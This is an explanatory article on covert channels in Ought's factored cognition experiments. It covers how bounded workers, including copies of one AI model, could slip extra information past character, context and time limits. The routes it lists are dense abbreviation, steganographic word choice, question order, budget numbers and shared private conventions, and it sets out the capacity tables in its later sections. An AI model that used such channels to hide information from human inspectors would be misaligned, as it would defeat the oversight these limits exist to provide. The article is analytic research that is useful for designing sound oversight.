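# Covert channels in task decomposition experiments: how bounded workers get around limits on what they read and write

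## What is a bounded worker, and why limit what it can read and write?

Factored cognition is a way of solving a hard task by splitting it into small pieces, each done by a person or AI model (a "worker") that does not see the whole. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, took up the idea as a possible way to supervise AI systems. If every step in a long piece of reasoning is small and written down, people can inspect the steps instead of trusting the result. Ought's later primer, *Factored Cognition*, describes the pieces as "small and mostly independent". To keep them independent, a designer limits how long each worker may think, what it may see and how much it may write. A covert channel is a way for information to get past these limits that the designer did not intend.

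Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* illustrates the method with arithmetic. A worker receives the question "What is 351 × 5019?" She asks for 300 × 5019 and gets 1,505,700, then asks for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950. Finally, she asks for the sum of those two figures and 5019, and replies with the result, 1,761,669. A different worker handles each sub-question and could split it further. The worker who multiplies 50 by 5019 never learns that the original question involved 351.

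The questions form a tree. One worker fills each node, or place in the tree, and the workspace is everything the worker can see and edit there: the question, her notes, the sub-questions she has asked and their answers. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who sat on Ought's board, coined the term "amplification" for letting a worker call on copies of itself. Many such calls make up an amplified system, which should be able to do more than the worker alone. The tree grows exponentially with each round of amplification, so the long-term plan is to train a fast model to imitate the whole tree, then build the next tree from copies of that model.

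### Time, context and text

Ought's usual time limit is 15 minutes per worker. Sub-questions make this limit harder to enforce, because a worker who asks one must wait for the answer, and if her clock stops while she waits, she gets extra time to think. Ought preferred to stop the clock and switch workers. One person works until she asks the first sub-question, and someone else takes over the workspace when the answer arrives, so any thoughts the first person didn't write down are lost.

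The limit on context serves a similar purpose. A worker sees her question and the answers to her own sub-questions, but nothing else from the tree. In a talk on the project, Ought (2018) argued that short times and isolated workspaces together guarantee that no unobserved state builds up, so all the thinking that passes from one worker to the next is written down.

Experimenters can also limit the amount of text, or more generally the bandwidth, which is the amount of information allowed into or out of a node. They often count it in characters. In Ought's illustrations, the questions and answers are a sentence or two long, though Ought expected the right amount to be at least slightly higher. A time limit also restricts text, since notes are only useful if the next worker can read them before her time runs out. This limit is very loose, because someone who reads 200 words a minute can read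 3,000 words in 15 minutes.

Taken literally, limits like these would rule out most interesting tasks, since a worker who may see only two sentences couldn't be asked about a novel. Ought addresses this with pointers, which are labels that stand for pieces of data and that a worker can pass on without reading the data. If the first worker writes her sub-question as "What is [300] * [5019]?", the next worker sees only "What is #1 * #2?". He can open #2 and find 5019, or leave both labels closed and ask another worker whether #1 is equal to 1. A book becomes a chain in which each label opens to show a sentence and the label for the next one, so a worker can start on it while seeing very little of it. The limit then applies to what a worker opens, however much data the worker passes on unread.

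### Two reasons for a limit

One reason for the limits is to test whether small, isolated pieces of thinking are enough for a hard task. Ought's test case is a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. Someone who had read that far would have solved dozens of easier problems and built up concepts and habits that she could not fully put into words. Ought wanted to know whether a crowd of people could do as well if none of them spent more than 15 minutes on the book. The answer is not obvious from theory. Ought pointed out that recursion with pointers can run any algorithm, so if the crowd fails, the reason is that nobody composed the right program out of short tasks. Ought went on to put such limits on real people.

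Leaks weaken the evidence from a success but not from a failure. When workers succeed, the reason may be that one well-informed worker passed its understanding down the tree, so the result shows little about what isolated workers can do. A failure still counts against decomposition, perhaps more heavily, because the workers failed even with extra information.

The other reason is security. In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Christiano worried about attacks, his term for messages that make a normally cooperative worker stop cooperating, as a clever argument for sabotage might. Adding more copies of the worker doesn't help, because the same argument would work on all of them. He proposed breaking every query into pieces so simple that people can check beforehand that none of them is an attack.

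He needed a measure of simplicity for this. If a random process picks the query Q with probability µ(Q), then the complexity of Q is −log µ(Q), so an unlikely query is a complex one. Half the time, the process takes a larger query and picks one of the sub-queries that come up in answering it. A sub-query that could have come from many larger queries gets probability from all of them. For example, "When did this happen?" might come up in answering a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu, so it can be simpler than either.

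The argument requires that if each parent produces N sub-queries, no single parent accounts for more than 1/(2N) of the total probability of a sub-query's possible parents. If N is 16, the limit is 1/32, so each sub-query has to discard about 5 bits of information about its parent. A worker must not be able to guess the parent query from the sub-query, so even a short sub-query breaks the condition if its wording reveals the context. Christiano had a low opinion of his own definition and expected someone to find a better one, but any version of the argument needs sub-queries to be simpler than their parents.

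### How small is small enough?

Christiano estimated how many queries people could test for attacks. One person producing a query every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people would produce two million. He suspected that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, which puts a test equivalent to 100 million random queries within reach. He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ queries to contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" at 10³⁰, and did not know where in between the trouble would start. These are one researcher's intuitions, and he did not report running such a search. A test equivalent to 10³⁰ random queries would take ten people about 5 × 10²⁰ years, even if they found attacks 1,000 times as often as random sampling would.

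Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, used these numbers to distinguish two kinds of worker, which he called "overseers". A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day, reads as much of the input as time allows, and handles any request in ordinary language. A low-bandwidth overseer may see only inputs from a finite set, small enough to check and small enough that a table of answers could in principle replace the person. This restriction covers the results of sub-queries as well as the original question, and everything else must be passed as pointers. Saunders took the low-bandwidth version seriously because a corrupted worker can corrupt others. A commenter on the post replied that bandwidth is a scale with an unrestricted human at one end, and that intuitions about what groups of people can do become less reliable as bandwidth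 falls.

Saunders gave 10⁸ as a probably safe size for the input set and 10³⁰ as a probably unsafe one, and attributed both to Christiano. He was paraphrasing Christiano, who counted random draws from his imagined process. By Christiano's measure, a long but common question can be simpler than a short string of gibberish. The two readings are still close, because at most 10⁸ different queries can each have a probability of at least one in 10⁸.

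These sizes are easier to handle in bits. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits. A choice from 10⁸ possible inputs therefore carries about 27 bits, and one from 10³⁰ carries about 100.

How much text that is depends on how predictable the text is. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon had people guess passages letter by letter and concluded that ordinary literary English carries about one bit per letter, because readers can predict most of what comes next. A letter picked at random from 26 carries 4.7 bits. Saunders listed four equivalents for his two sizes, and the table compares them with the calculated values. The calculation for prose uses Shannon's one bit per character and his average word length of 4.5 letters, plus a space.

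| Unit | Bits per unit | Saunders's range | Range by calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale pixel with 16 shades | 4 | 6 to 24 | 6.6 to 24.9 |
| Arbitrary lower-case letter | 4.7 | 5 to 20 | 5.7 to 21.2 |
| Arbitrary word from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 13.3 | 2 to 7 | 2.0 to 7.5 |
| Word of ordinary English prose | about 5.5 | 10 to 38 | 4.8 to 18.1 |

The first three rows agree after rounding, but the prose row doesn't. Its range of 10 to 38 words implies roughly 2.6 bits per word, or about 0.6 bits per letter. That is the low end of the 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character that Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, credits to Shannon. Saunders may have chosen the lowest estimate, or he may have mistaken a figure in bits per letter for one in bits per word. Working from word frequencies alone, Shannon got 11.82 bits per word, which he divided by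 4.5 to get 2.62 bits per letter. Using 2.62 bits per word reproduces Saunders's range almost exactly, while 11.82 would give about two to eight words. On the middle estimate, the probably safe message is a phrase of about five words. The 3,000 words that a high-bandwidth overseer can read in 15 minutes contain more than 10,000 bits.

Workers this restricted lose real abilities, which gives them a reason to get a little more information through than the limits allow. Christiano accepted that no translator in his scheme would look at a whole French sentence, so the translations would get worse. He also accepted that after enough rounds the system might know no French and have to fall back on a dictionary. He called the result an "impoverished overseer", able to answer only the billion most common queries.

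### Covert channels

The term "covert channel" comes from computer security. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to keep the program from passing that data to its owner. Lampson first required that the program keep no memory between calls, which is close to what Ought asks of its workers. He then listed ways the program could still leak the data. It could leave a file where its owner will find it, encode the data in the bill, which the owner must receive, or vary its load on the machine so that another program could read the data from changes in performance. This last channel is noisy and may be very slow, but a suitable code will transmit the data reliably as long as the program's load has some effect on performance.

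Lampson reserved "covert" for routes like the last, which nobody built to carry information, and he classed the bill as a legitimate channel misused. Later usage shifted, and Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, applies "covert channel" to parties who communicate despite being forbidden to, and "information hiding" to parties who may talk only about certain subjects but slip something extra into the permitted talk. Workers in a question tree are mostly in the second position, since a parent must be able to ask a child questions. A wide sense of "covert channel" therefore suits them better, covering any route by which information passes without the designers intending it.

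In Ought's scheme, a worker who asks a sub-question limits how many further calls can be used to answer it, and the answer comes back with the number actually used. If the limit is 1,023 calls and the worker who asked can see the count, the worker who answers can choose any of 1,024 values and so convey ten bits beyond what the answer contains.

The same information can pass openly in one design and covertly in another. Ought describes an optional command that gives a worker a pointer to the computation above her, so that she can find out which unit of measurement would be most useful in her reply. Without that command, a parent can still convey much the same information by asking for the size of a football field "for someone ordering turf".

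A worker can pass on information through the wording or arrangement of its questions. Each question may be plain and honest, but the choice of what to ask and how to ask it can convey something extra. Order can carry information too. Three sub-questions can be arranged in six ways, so their order can convey up to 2.6 bits to anyone who later sees the list.

Dense text openly packs far more information into each character than ordinary prose does, using abbreviations, symbols or dropped vowels. A 50-character limit allows about 50 bits of ordinary English, but almost 240 bits if any string of letters and spaces is allowed. So a character limit fixes the number of bits only if the writing style is also fixed.

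Steganography hides a message inside text that looks ordinary, for instance through an agreed code in which "big" means yes and "large" means no. Millen's standard example is a picture with a message hidden in the two lowest-order bits of every pixel, where nobody looking at the picture will notice it. The reader needs the code to recover the message, and an inspector without the code sees nothing odd.

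None of this requires an intention to deceive. A worker who drops vowels to fit under a character cap is trying to be helpful, and so is the parent who mentions the turf. Workers can even share a private code without having agreed on one. In one of his experiments, Shannon replaced each letter his reader guessed correctly with a dash, which removed 89 of the passage's 129 characters. The result would baffle most people, but a mathematically identical twin of the reader would make the same guesses and could restore the full text. Two copies of one AI model are much closer to being such twins than any two people are.

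## What happened when researchers put such limits on people?

Ought's earliest trials had no isolation. In the first half of 2018, Ought built Mosaic, a web app for question trees, and tried it informally with one user at a time. A person who fills every node alone still remembers the top question when she reaches the bottom one. Ought thought it should already have run a basic experiment with several users, and it planned one with about five people to learn how much harder the work gets with "true isolation".

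By the end of the year, Ought (2018) had run about 100 participant-hours of experiments, half in Mosaic and half in a second app, Relay. It described them as exploratory work to improve the method, and did not expect them to provide much evidence for or against factored cognition. However, the experiments show how people behave under such limits and how much participants could still learn by other routes.

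### Mosaic: 90 seconds per workspace

Ought held seven one-hour online sessions in Mosaic over two months, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. A participant saw one workspace at a time and generally had 90 seconds to work on it. If she asked a sub-question, she could pass some of her time on to whoever answered it. A scheduler in the app kept two people from working in the same workspace at once, spread the work evenly over the top-level questions and put sub-questions before their parent questions. Ought had expected a human manager to do this scheduling, but it proved too difficult.

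A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when the group split it up, so the participants finished only a few of the questions they tried. Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time. The 90-second time limit forces people to divide the work, but Ought came to worry that the "frantic action" it causes makes the problem harder than necessary. A group that fails under those conditions may have failed because of haste, so its failure is weak evidence about decomposition.

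Ought became more optimistic about limiting characters instead, for example to 400 characters in and out of each workspace. A person reading 200 words a minute can read 300 words, or about 1,650 characters, in 90 seconds, so a 400-character cap lets in only about a quarter as much text. But she can think for as long as she likes. This is closer to what Ought wanted to test, because the cap restricts what a worker knows without making her reason badly. She also has time to work out how to fit more information into 400 characters.

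A character cap covers only the text that passes through the workspace, and Mosaic's participants had other ways to share information. They discussed strategy and problems in a chat during the session, and they built up a shared strategy document over several sessions. Ought also wanted a mostly persistent group, because people needed practice to get good at splitting questions. These practices had sensible reasons, but they meant that a worker could know more than her workspace showed. For example, someone could mention in the chat a passage she had just read. People who have worked together for weeks can also say more within a cap, since a phrase the group has used before can stand for a whole procedure.

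The participants' own memories may have been a bigger gap. One session that Ought described in detail had five top-level questions. Someone who worked the whole hour at 90 seconds a turn would fill 40 workspaces, an average of eight in each of the five trees. The real number was lower because part of the hour went on discussion, but most participants probably returned to the same tree several times. Ought's description of the scheduler does not mention keeping people out of trees they had already worked on.

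To save time, Ought added "oracles", users with unlimited budgets and full background information. Oracles directly answer the sub-questions that would reveal least about whether decomposition works. The other workers in the tree haven't read everything, so an oracle can pass them information they didn't ask for. For example, if a worker asks what one word in the passage means, an oracle who knows the top-level question can see why the worker is asking and reply with what the worker should have asked about. Ought did not describe any rule against this.

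Using SAT reading questions causes a further problem, because test takers get many of them right without seeing the passage. Katz and colleagues reported this in 1991 and defended the finding against critics in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*. So when a group of isolated workers picks the right answer, the wording of the question and the choices may have been enough, without any information about the text being passed up the tree. A comparison group that saw the questions without the passage would show how often this happens, but Ought did not report one for Mosaic.

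### Relay: ten minutes and a shared document

In Relay, participants worked one after another, rather than in a tree, on a puzzle from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems. Each had 10 minutes, then left the notes and code for the next person. Ought wanted to see what strategies people would come up with if nobody made them ask sub-questions. The 98 people who signed up made 281 attempts on 40 problems over about 47 hours and solved four of the problems.

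The notes were the intended channel here, and Ought set no limit on their length. The only limit was time, which was enough for a player to read about 2,000 words if she did nothing else. Most of the strategies that Ought found helpful made the handover easier to understand. Players spent part of their turn planning the next player's turn, restated the problem in simpler terms, wrote tests for parts of the solution and kept lists that marked good next steps. Ought hoped they would do this, but the same skill would help someone get more information past a character cap.

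Players could also carry knowledge from one turn to another outside the notes. Relay let them chat with each other and look back at problems they had worked on. Anyone who took a second turn on a problem would also remember things that the notes left out. Second turns were probably uncommon, since players averaged fewer than three attempts each across 40 problems, but a few keen players may have made many of the attempts.

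Ought complained that the players had too little in common. Most needed several attempts before they learned to make small contributions that helped the next person. They also couldn't be sure that the code strangers had left them was free of bugs, and sometimes it wasn't. Ought therefore switched to small teams, as it had in Mosaic. Teams should perform better, but teammates share more unwritten knowledge than strangers do, so it is harder to credit a team's success to the notes.

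The 36 unsolved problems aren't strong evidence against decomposition either. Leaks can't explain the failures, but some participants could not have solved the problems even working alone. The average problem also got only seven attempts, or 70 minutes of work, and each new player had to use part of her turn to catch up.

### A judge who may read 650 characters

In March 2019, Ought began splitting up a different kind of task. Instead of producing answers, such as a list of all the nouns in a sentence, participants now decided which of two proposed answers was better. Ought called this factored evaluation. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku puzzle. If experts can already produce good answers, the remaining problem is to work out which expert to believe.

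In the new experiments, a judge had to answer a question such as what a reviewer for Pitchfork, a music magazine, thought of an album. She could read at most 650 characters, so she never saw the whole review. Two experts who had read it each gave her an answer. One was honest, and the other was trying to trick her into accepting a plausible but wrong answer. She could ask them up to six questions. Neither expert could lie about a quotation or its position in the text, so she could rely only on quotations. Each question started a new round, in which a different judge chose between the experts' answers to it under the same rules. The process ended when judges could decide without asking further questions.

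Giving each question a different judge should keep what one judge reads away from the others, but Ought didn't have enough participants to do this. Its most extreme tree ran for over two months without finishing, and by then it had 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments shared among 22 participants, or nearly nine each. Including the original question, there were 43 questions to judge, so some people would have had to judge more than one. Someone who judges two questions in the same tree can see up to 1,300 characters of material about the review instead of 650.

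The experts' writing style was another possible covert channel. Ought thanked its participants for sneaking jokes into their malicious answers. The jokes were presumably harmless, but they show that the answers had room for content the task didn't need. If the jokes appeared only in malicious answers, a judge who knew about the habit could have identified the malicious expert without weighing any evidence. Ought did not say whether this happened.

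Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people tried to win, but many of the strategies participants tried were too closely fitted to the rules of the game and to Pitchfork reviews to be useful elsewhere. By late 2019, Ought had not yet shown that judges could reliably pick the honest answer. So that the trees could be finished, it introduced a version in which the two experts agree to explore only one path and concede the rest. It also planned to give each step to several people and let them vote, because even skilled participants sometimes misread a question. Voting reduces careless errors, but every extra vote requires another person who hasn't seen the rest of the tree.

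### Claim trees: one step per judge

Ought used several judges per step in its next experiment, published in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true or at least 90% confident that it was false, and built an argument for it either way. Another expert chose quotes from the review to rebut the argument.

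Each claim came in versions of different depth. Depth 0 was the claim alone. At depth 1, quotes from the review supported the claim directly. At depth 2, several subclaims supported the claim, and quotes supported each subclaim. A judge saw a single step and estimated the probability that its claim or subclaim was true. At the top of a depth-2 tree, the judge had to assume that the subclaims were true and estimate how likely the main claim was given them. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

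This design closed some of the routes in the earlier experiments, because judges wrote no sub-questions and passed on no notes. They explained their judgments in writing, but only their percentages counted towards the result. However, most of the text a judge read was chosen or written by experts who had seen the whole review and knew whether the claim was true. The experts who wrote the claims were Ought employees who understood the experiment's purpose, and Ought acknowledged that this might have biased them.

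Ought built 51 trees and analysed the 49 that had at least four judgments for every step. Of these, 24 had true claims and 25 had false ones. Participants made 2,722 judgments in all.

### Does the claim give away its own truth?

An invented false claim may look different from a true one, for example by being oddly specific or less like something a critic would write. Judges could then do well without learning anything from the argument, and the experimenters would wrongly credit the tree. Participants may also have seen the film.

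The depth-0 version checks for both problems by showing people only the claim and asking them to guess whether it is true. If they do better than chance, they must be using the wording or something they already knew. In Ought's test, participants guessed correctly for 20 of the 51 claims, or 39%. Ought also collected 826 probability estimates for bare claims, about 17 per claim (Ought reports 18.86, which doesn't match its totals). The median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims.

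The 39% success rate comes from only 51 claims, and its 95% confidence interval (Wilson) runs from about 27% to 53%. That range includes the 50% expected by chance, and people guessing by coin toss would get 20 or fewer right about 8% of the time. The top of the interval is three percentage points above chance, so the test could have missed a leak of roughly that size. These figures assume that the 51 guesses were independent. If a few people made most of them, the uncertainty is larger.

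The upper limit is low partly because the participants did unusually badly. A test with 51 claims is not very sensitive. Participants would have needed at least 32 correct guesses to beat chance at the usual 5% significance level. If the wording had raised their accuracy to 60%, they would have reached 32 only about two times in five.

The bottom of the interval matters too, because wording that consistently misleads people still carries information. If people are right only 27% of the time, someone who knows this can reverse their guesses and be right 73% of the time. Assuming people misjudge true and false claims equally often, each claim would then reveal about 0.16 bits of information about whether it is true, compared with less than 0.003 bits if people were right 53% of the time.

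The depth-0 test also covers only the main claim. An expert might reveal the answer through the wording of a subclaim or the choice of quotes, and Ought did not report a similar test for those.

Judges who saw arguments did better than this baseline. To compare the depths, Ought chose the settings for combining judgments separately at each depth. It looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true.

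| Version | Correct overall | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 28 of 51 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Depth 1 | 33 of 51 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| Depth 2 | 34 of 49 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

The depth-0 score looks slightly better than chance only because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. Rejecting every claim would have scored 26 of 51. Ought also chose the settings for the deeper trees after seeing the data. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and three other settings for combining their judgments gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%. Ought concluded that judges who each see one step can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones, but that the method was brittle.

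Some of the errors came from the limits themselves. Ought examined the nine false claims that passed under one setting and found that in eight cases, the judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. Rebuttals were supposed to warn them, but each had to be a short quote from the review. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. Clues to their real age were scattered through the review and couldn't fit into a 200-character quote. In some cases 300 characters would have been enough, but in others the relevant context was spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters. Ought suggested letting the rebutting expert make claims in their own words. That would help honest experts explain a flaw, but it would also let them tell the judge much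 more than a quote can.

### Contamination and unequal context

Many participants judged several steps of the same tree. Ought called the danger "information contamination", meaning that a person judges a step differently than they would have with no context. For example, someone who has seen weak quotes behind a subclaim may struggle to assume the subclaim is true when judging the main claim.

This was hard to avoid because a depth-2 tree had about four steps and received about 32 judgments. To give each judge only one step, Ought would have needed about 32 people for that tree and another seven for the depth-1 version. The same people could have worked on other trees, but Ought would still have needed a large pool of people available at the right times.

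Ought avoided assigning people to a tree they had already worked on when it could, and never showed anyone both the depth-1 and the depth-2 version. It also asked participants whether they were contaminated and discarded the judgments of those who said yes. Asking only works when people notice the contamination. Someone who half remembers a quote from last week may raise an estimate from 50% to 65% without knowing why. Ought did not report how many judgments it discarded, or whether people new to a tree judged differently from those who had seen part of it, so the size of the effect is unknown. It also needed more judgments and a steady supply of work for participants, so it accepted some risk of contamination to collect more data where possible. It suggested using a larger pool of people in future.

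The judges also differed in how much text they could read. At the top of a depth-2 tree, a judge saw up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 characters of rebuttal. Every depth-1 judge saw 200 characters of quotes and 200 of rebuttal. If depth 2 had done much better, the extra text might have been the reason, not the extra layer of argument. Ought did not correct for this. It noted that some of the extra characters were template text with no new information, and recommended giving every judge the same amount next time. The difference mattered little, because depth 2 did hardly better than depth 1 even with the extra text.

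It is not clear whether there was another round of experiments. Evans (2020) shared the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. In a comment, Wei Dai wrote that the results did not seem very conclusive and that he could find nothing more recent. Someone later asked whether anybody was still researching factored cognition, apart from its use in Elicit, Ought's AI research assistant. Ought's chief operating officer, jungofthewon, replied, "Outside of Elicit, not sure."

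Ought's updates on these experiments mention contamination but no case of a participant deliberately smuggling information past a limit. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because the updates are summaries, and the participants' tricks and complaints went into separate feedback and strategy documents. The rules also gave participants little reason to think of such tricks as smuggling. Ought first asked users to hold back, for instance by not opening too many pointers, but later adopted a "no holds barred" rule that let participants do whatever Mosaic allowed to solve the overall question, which would have included inventing an abbreviation to fit more under the cap.

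## How can a message within the limit carry more than was intended?

A worker can obey a limit and still pass on more than the designer intended. A character cap is easy to enforce because software can count characters, but the designer cares about how much the receiver learns, which depends on how densely the sender writes and on what the two of them already know.

### Characters and bits

Ought suggested a cap of 400 characters per workspace. At Shannon's rate of about one bit per character, 400 characters of ordinary prose carry about 400 bits. But a standard keyboard has 95 printable characters, counting the space, and each character chosen freely from these carries log₂ 95, or 6.57 bits, so 400 of them carry about 2,630 bits. A message that dense would look like noise, and no person would write one, but a cap on characters doesn't rule it out.

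Under a 400-character cap, ordinary prose can carry four times the 100 bits of Saunders's probably unsafe set, and a message can carry up to 26 times the 100 bits if workers may type anything. To stay within 100 bits, a designer could allow about 100 characters of prose, or 15 characters of any kind. For his probably safe set of 10⁸ inputs, the limits are about 27 characters of prose or four of any kind. Ought wanted a cap that would make people split their tasks, and 400 characters is small enough for that when the source is a 5,000-character review, but it is far too large for Christiano's check for attacks.

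A cap on each message also doesn't limit the total. If a 400-character cap applies to each answer separately, a worker who asks six sub-questions can receive 2,400 characters of prose, or about 2,400 bits, without any message breaking the rule. If the cap covers everything that enters the workspace, the six answers must share 400 characters, or about 12 words each. Even this stricter rule doesn't limit what someone can read by working in several workspaces of the same tree.

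Writers can exceed one bit per character without strange symbols by leaving out the predictable parts of their prose, if the reader can restore them. Kreiss, Venugopalan and colleagues, in *Practical Challenges for Investigating Abbreviation Strategies*, describe a language model that can restore a sentence from the first letter of each word, which saves up to 77% of the keystrokes. At that rate, 400 characters stand for about 1,700 characters of prose. This is a best case, and the sentences a model can restore are the predictable ones, which carry fewer bits to begin with. Still, an AI worker could take in several times as much text as the cap suggests, while a person checking the exchange would see only initials.

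People left to themselves seem to shorten messages differently. Kreiss and colleagues asked 74 people to cut messages as far as they could while keeping them good enough for a purpose such as telling the reader what to bring from the shop. Participants could delete letters or words but not rewrite. Most of them cut content and paid less attention to abbreviating words. They were summarising, which is what a designer hopes a cap will produce. However, these participants knew which facts the reader needed. A worker in a question tree often doesn't know which details will matter further up, so she has more reason to keep everything and abbreviate.

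### Shared history shortens messages

Compressing a message works much better between people who know each other's habits. Languages tend to give short words to common meanings, and Kanwal, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and the Principle of Least Effort*, used an invented language to find out why. Participants learned names for two objects, one of which appeared three times as often as the other. Each object had its own seven-letter name, "zopekil" or "zopudon", and both shared the short name "zop". In one version, pairs then played a game that rewarded both speed and accuracy, in which one player told the other which object was on the screen. Players came to use "zop" for the common object and the long name for the rare one. This pattern didn't appear in versions without pressure to be both fast and accurate.

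If both players follow the pattern, the average name length falls from seven letters to four, and they never confuse the objects. A newcomer who had learned the same names would still find "zop" ambiguous. A worker who has to stay under a cap and wants the right answer faces the same two pressures.

Repeated reference games show the effect in ordinary English. One person sees which of several odd shapes is the target and describes it so that a partner can pick it out. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs ran a well-known version in 1986 with eight pairs. *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (Hawkins, Frank and Goodman, 2019) analysed an online version in which 83 pairs typed messages to each other about 12 shapes. Each shape came up once in each of six rounds, and after every turn both partners learned whether the choice was right. The messages had no length limit, yet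 the descriptions became much shorter from round to round. The share of listeners who sent at least one message back, often a question, fell from 75% in the first round to 4% in the last.

The standard example is a 1964 experiment in which partners eventually shortened their description of a shape from "the one that looks like an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" (68 characters) to "martini" (seven). If there are 12 shapes to choose from, both versions give the partner the same 3.6 bits. A 400-character message can hold five of the long descriptions or 50 of the short ones, so a cap set with strangers in mind lets partners who have been through a few rounds together send ten times as much information.

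Some of this comes from experience with particular shapes, not just general practice at the game. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), listeners sped up significantly more on shapes their pair had discussed repeatedly than on control shapes. Hawkins and colleagues found that speakers shortened a description more after their partner had chosen correctly than after a mistake, and that this affected only the shape being described. Different pairs also settled on different labels for the same shape. About 43% of the words in the final labels did not appear in the speaker's first description, so even someone who had read the first round could have trouble with the last one. According to *From partners to populations* (2021), a review of such experiments, conventions that people build with one partner do not necessarily transfer to others.

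Ought created these conditions by using a persistent group of participants and letting them chat. In many AI systems, each worker starts with an empty context, so two models can't build up a shared history through conversation. But copies of one model share their training, which can also teach them signals.

### Can a competent outsider read the message?

An honest summary can be told from a private code by checking whether an outsider could use it. The outsider should have the receiver's skills and task instructions, but no history with the sender. For example, a worker reporting on a chapter of a novel might write "Narrator distrusts uncle, sells farm anyway bc debt", which is dense but usable by any competent reader. "Like Tuesday's one, but the uncle" is shorter, but means nothing to someone who wasn't there on Tuesday. If neither the receiver nor the outsider can use a message, it is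 just a bad message. If the receiver acts correctly on it and the outsider can't, the receiver must be drawing on something from outside the workspace.

The result of the test depends on who the outsider is. A layperson would reject messages written in medical abbreviations, even though other doctors could read them. A language model may accept a row of initials that it can expand but no human reader can. If the limits are meant to let people inspect the reasoning, the outsider should be a person. Another copy of the receiving model is a poor outsider because, like the identical twin in Shannon's experiment, it shares whatever the two workers share.

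A message can pass this test and still carry extra information in its wording. The outsider will understand "How old is the narrator?" without noticing that the sender could have written "What is the narrator's age?"

### Wording, order, budgets and pointers

Suppose a worker can phrase a question in eight ways that sound equally natural. Her choice can carry log₂ 8, or 3 bits, to a receiver who knows what each phrasing stands for. Ten such questions can carry 30 bits, slightly more than the 27 bits in Saunders's probably safe set of inputs, and each one will look ordinary to an inspector. The order of five sub-questions adds 6.9 bits, since there are 120 ways to arrange them.

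A worker in a question tree makes other choices too, such as how much time to pass on with a sub-question. In the design with pointers, when a worker opens a pointer, a line in the workspace records it, so the next person to take over can see which ones she opened. The table shows how much information some of these choices can carry, using made-up but plausible numbers of options.

| Choice | Options | Capacity in bits | Who could read it |
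|---|---|---|---|
| Phrasing of one question | 8 | 3 | Whoever answers it |
| Phrasing of ten questions | 8¹⁰ | 30 | Someone who sees all ten |
| Order of five sub-questions | 120 | 6.9 | The next worker in the same workspace |
| Time passed on, 10 to 80 seconds in steps of 10 | 8 | 3 | Whoever answers the sub-question |
| Time passed on, 1 to 89 seconds in whole seconds | 89 | 6.5 | Whoever answers the sub-question |
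| Which of eight pointers a worker opens | 256 | 8 | The next worker in the same workspace |
| Delay before replying, if the reader can tell four lengths apart | 4 | 2 | Someone who watches the reply arrive |

These figures are upper limits. A sender reaches them only if she uses every option equally often, the receiver knows the code and nothing garbles the signal. If she uses one phrasing half the time and divides the rest evenly among the other seven, her choice carries 2.4 bits instead of three. Delays are especially unreliable in Mosaic because its scheduler makes it hard for the receiver to tell a slow worker from a long queue.

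Isolation also helps. If ten different people answer the ten questions, each gets only 3 bits rather than all 30, unless they share what they received. None of them can see the order of the questions. But a later worker who takes over the parent's workspace sees the whole list, and so does anyone with access to a record of the tree.

Some features let workers use a channel repeatedly. In one of Ought's proposals, a parent can raise a child's budget after the child's first answer, which brings the child's workspace up for editing again. Each increase is a new number, so a parent could send a series of numbers without writing any words. Another proposed command lets a worker examine a finished computation and ask how much budget its parts spent, so workers far away in the tree could also read a signal in the budgets.

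### The parent who already suspects the answer

Signals like these work only if both sides know the code. Information can also leak in a more ordinary way, without a code or any bad intention, as when a parent's questions reveal her hunch.

Suppose a reading test has a passage about Clara, a young violinist who gets a letter offering her a place in a city orchestra. She reads it twice, puts it in the drawer where she keeps her mother's letters, and tells her brother she will reply after the harvest. The test asks whether Clara feels indifferent, torn, insulted or overjoyed about the offer. The parent has opened only the last few words of the passage and suspects that she is indifferent.

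The parent asks one worker, "Which line shows that Clara doesn't care about the offer?" He searches the passage and sends back the line about the harvest. She asks another, "Does Clara put the letter away without answering it?", and he says yes. She asks a third whether Clara puts the farm before her music, and he replies that Clara does mean to get the harvest in first. The three answers agree, and the parent picks "indifferent".

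All three workers gave reasonable answers to their questions. But none mentioned that Clara read the letter twice, or what else was in the drawer, because nobody asked. Asking "What does Clara do with the letter?" would have brought up both details, which suggest that she is torn.

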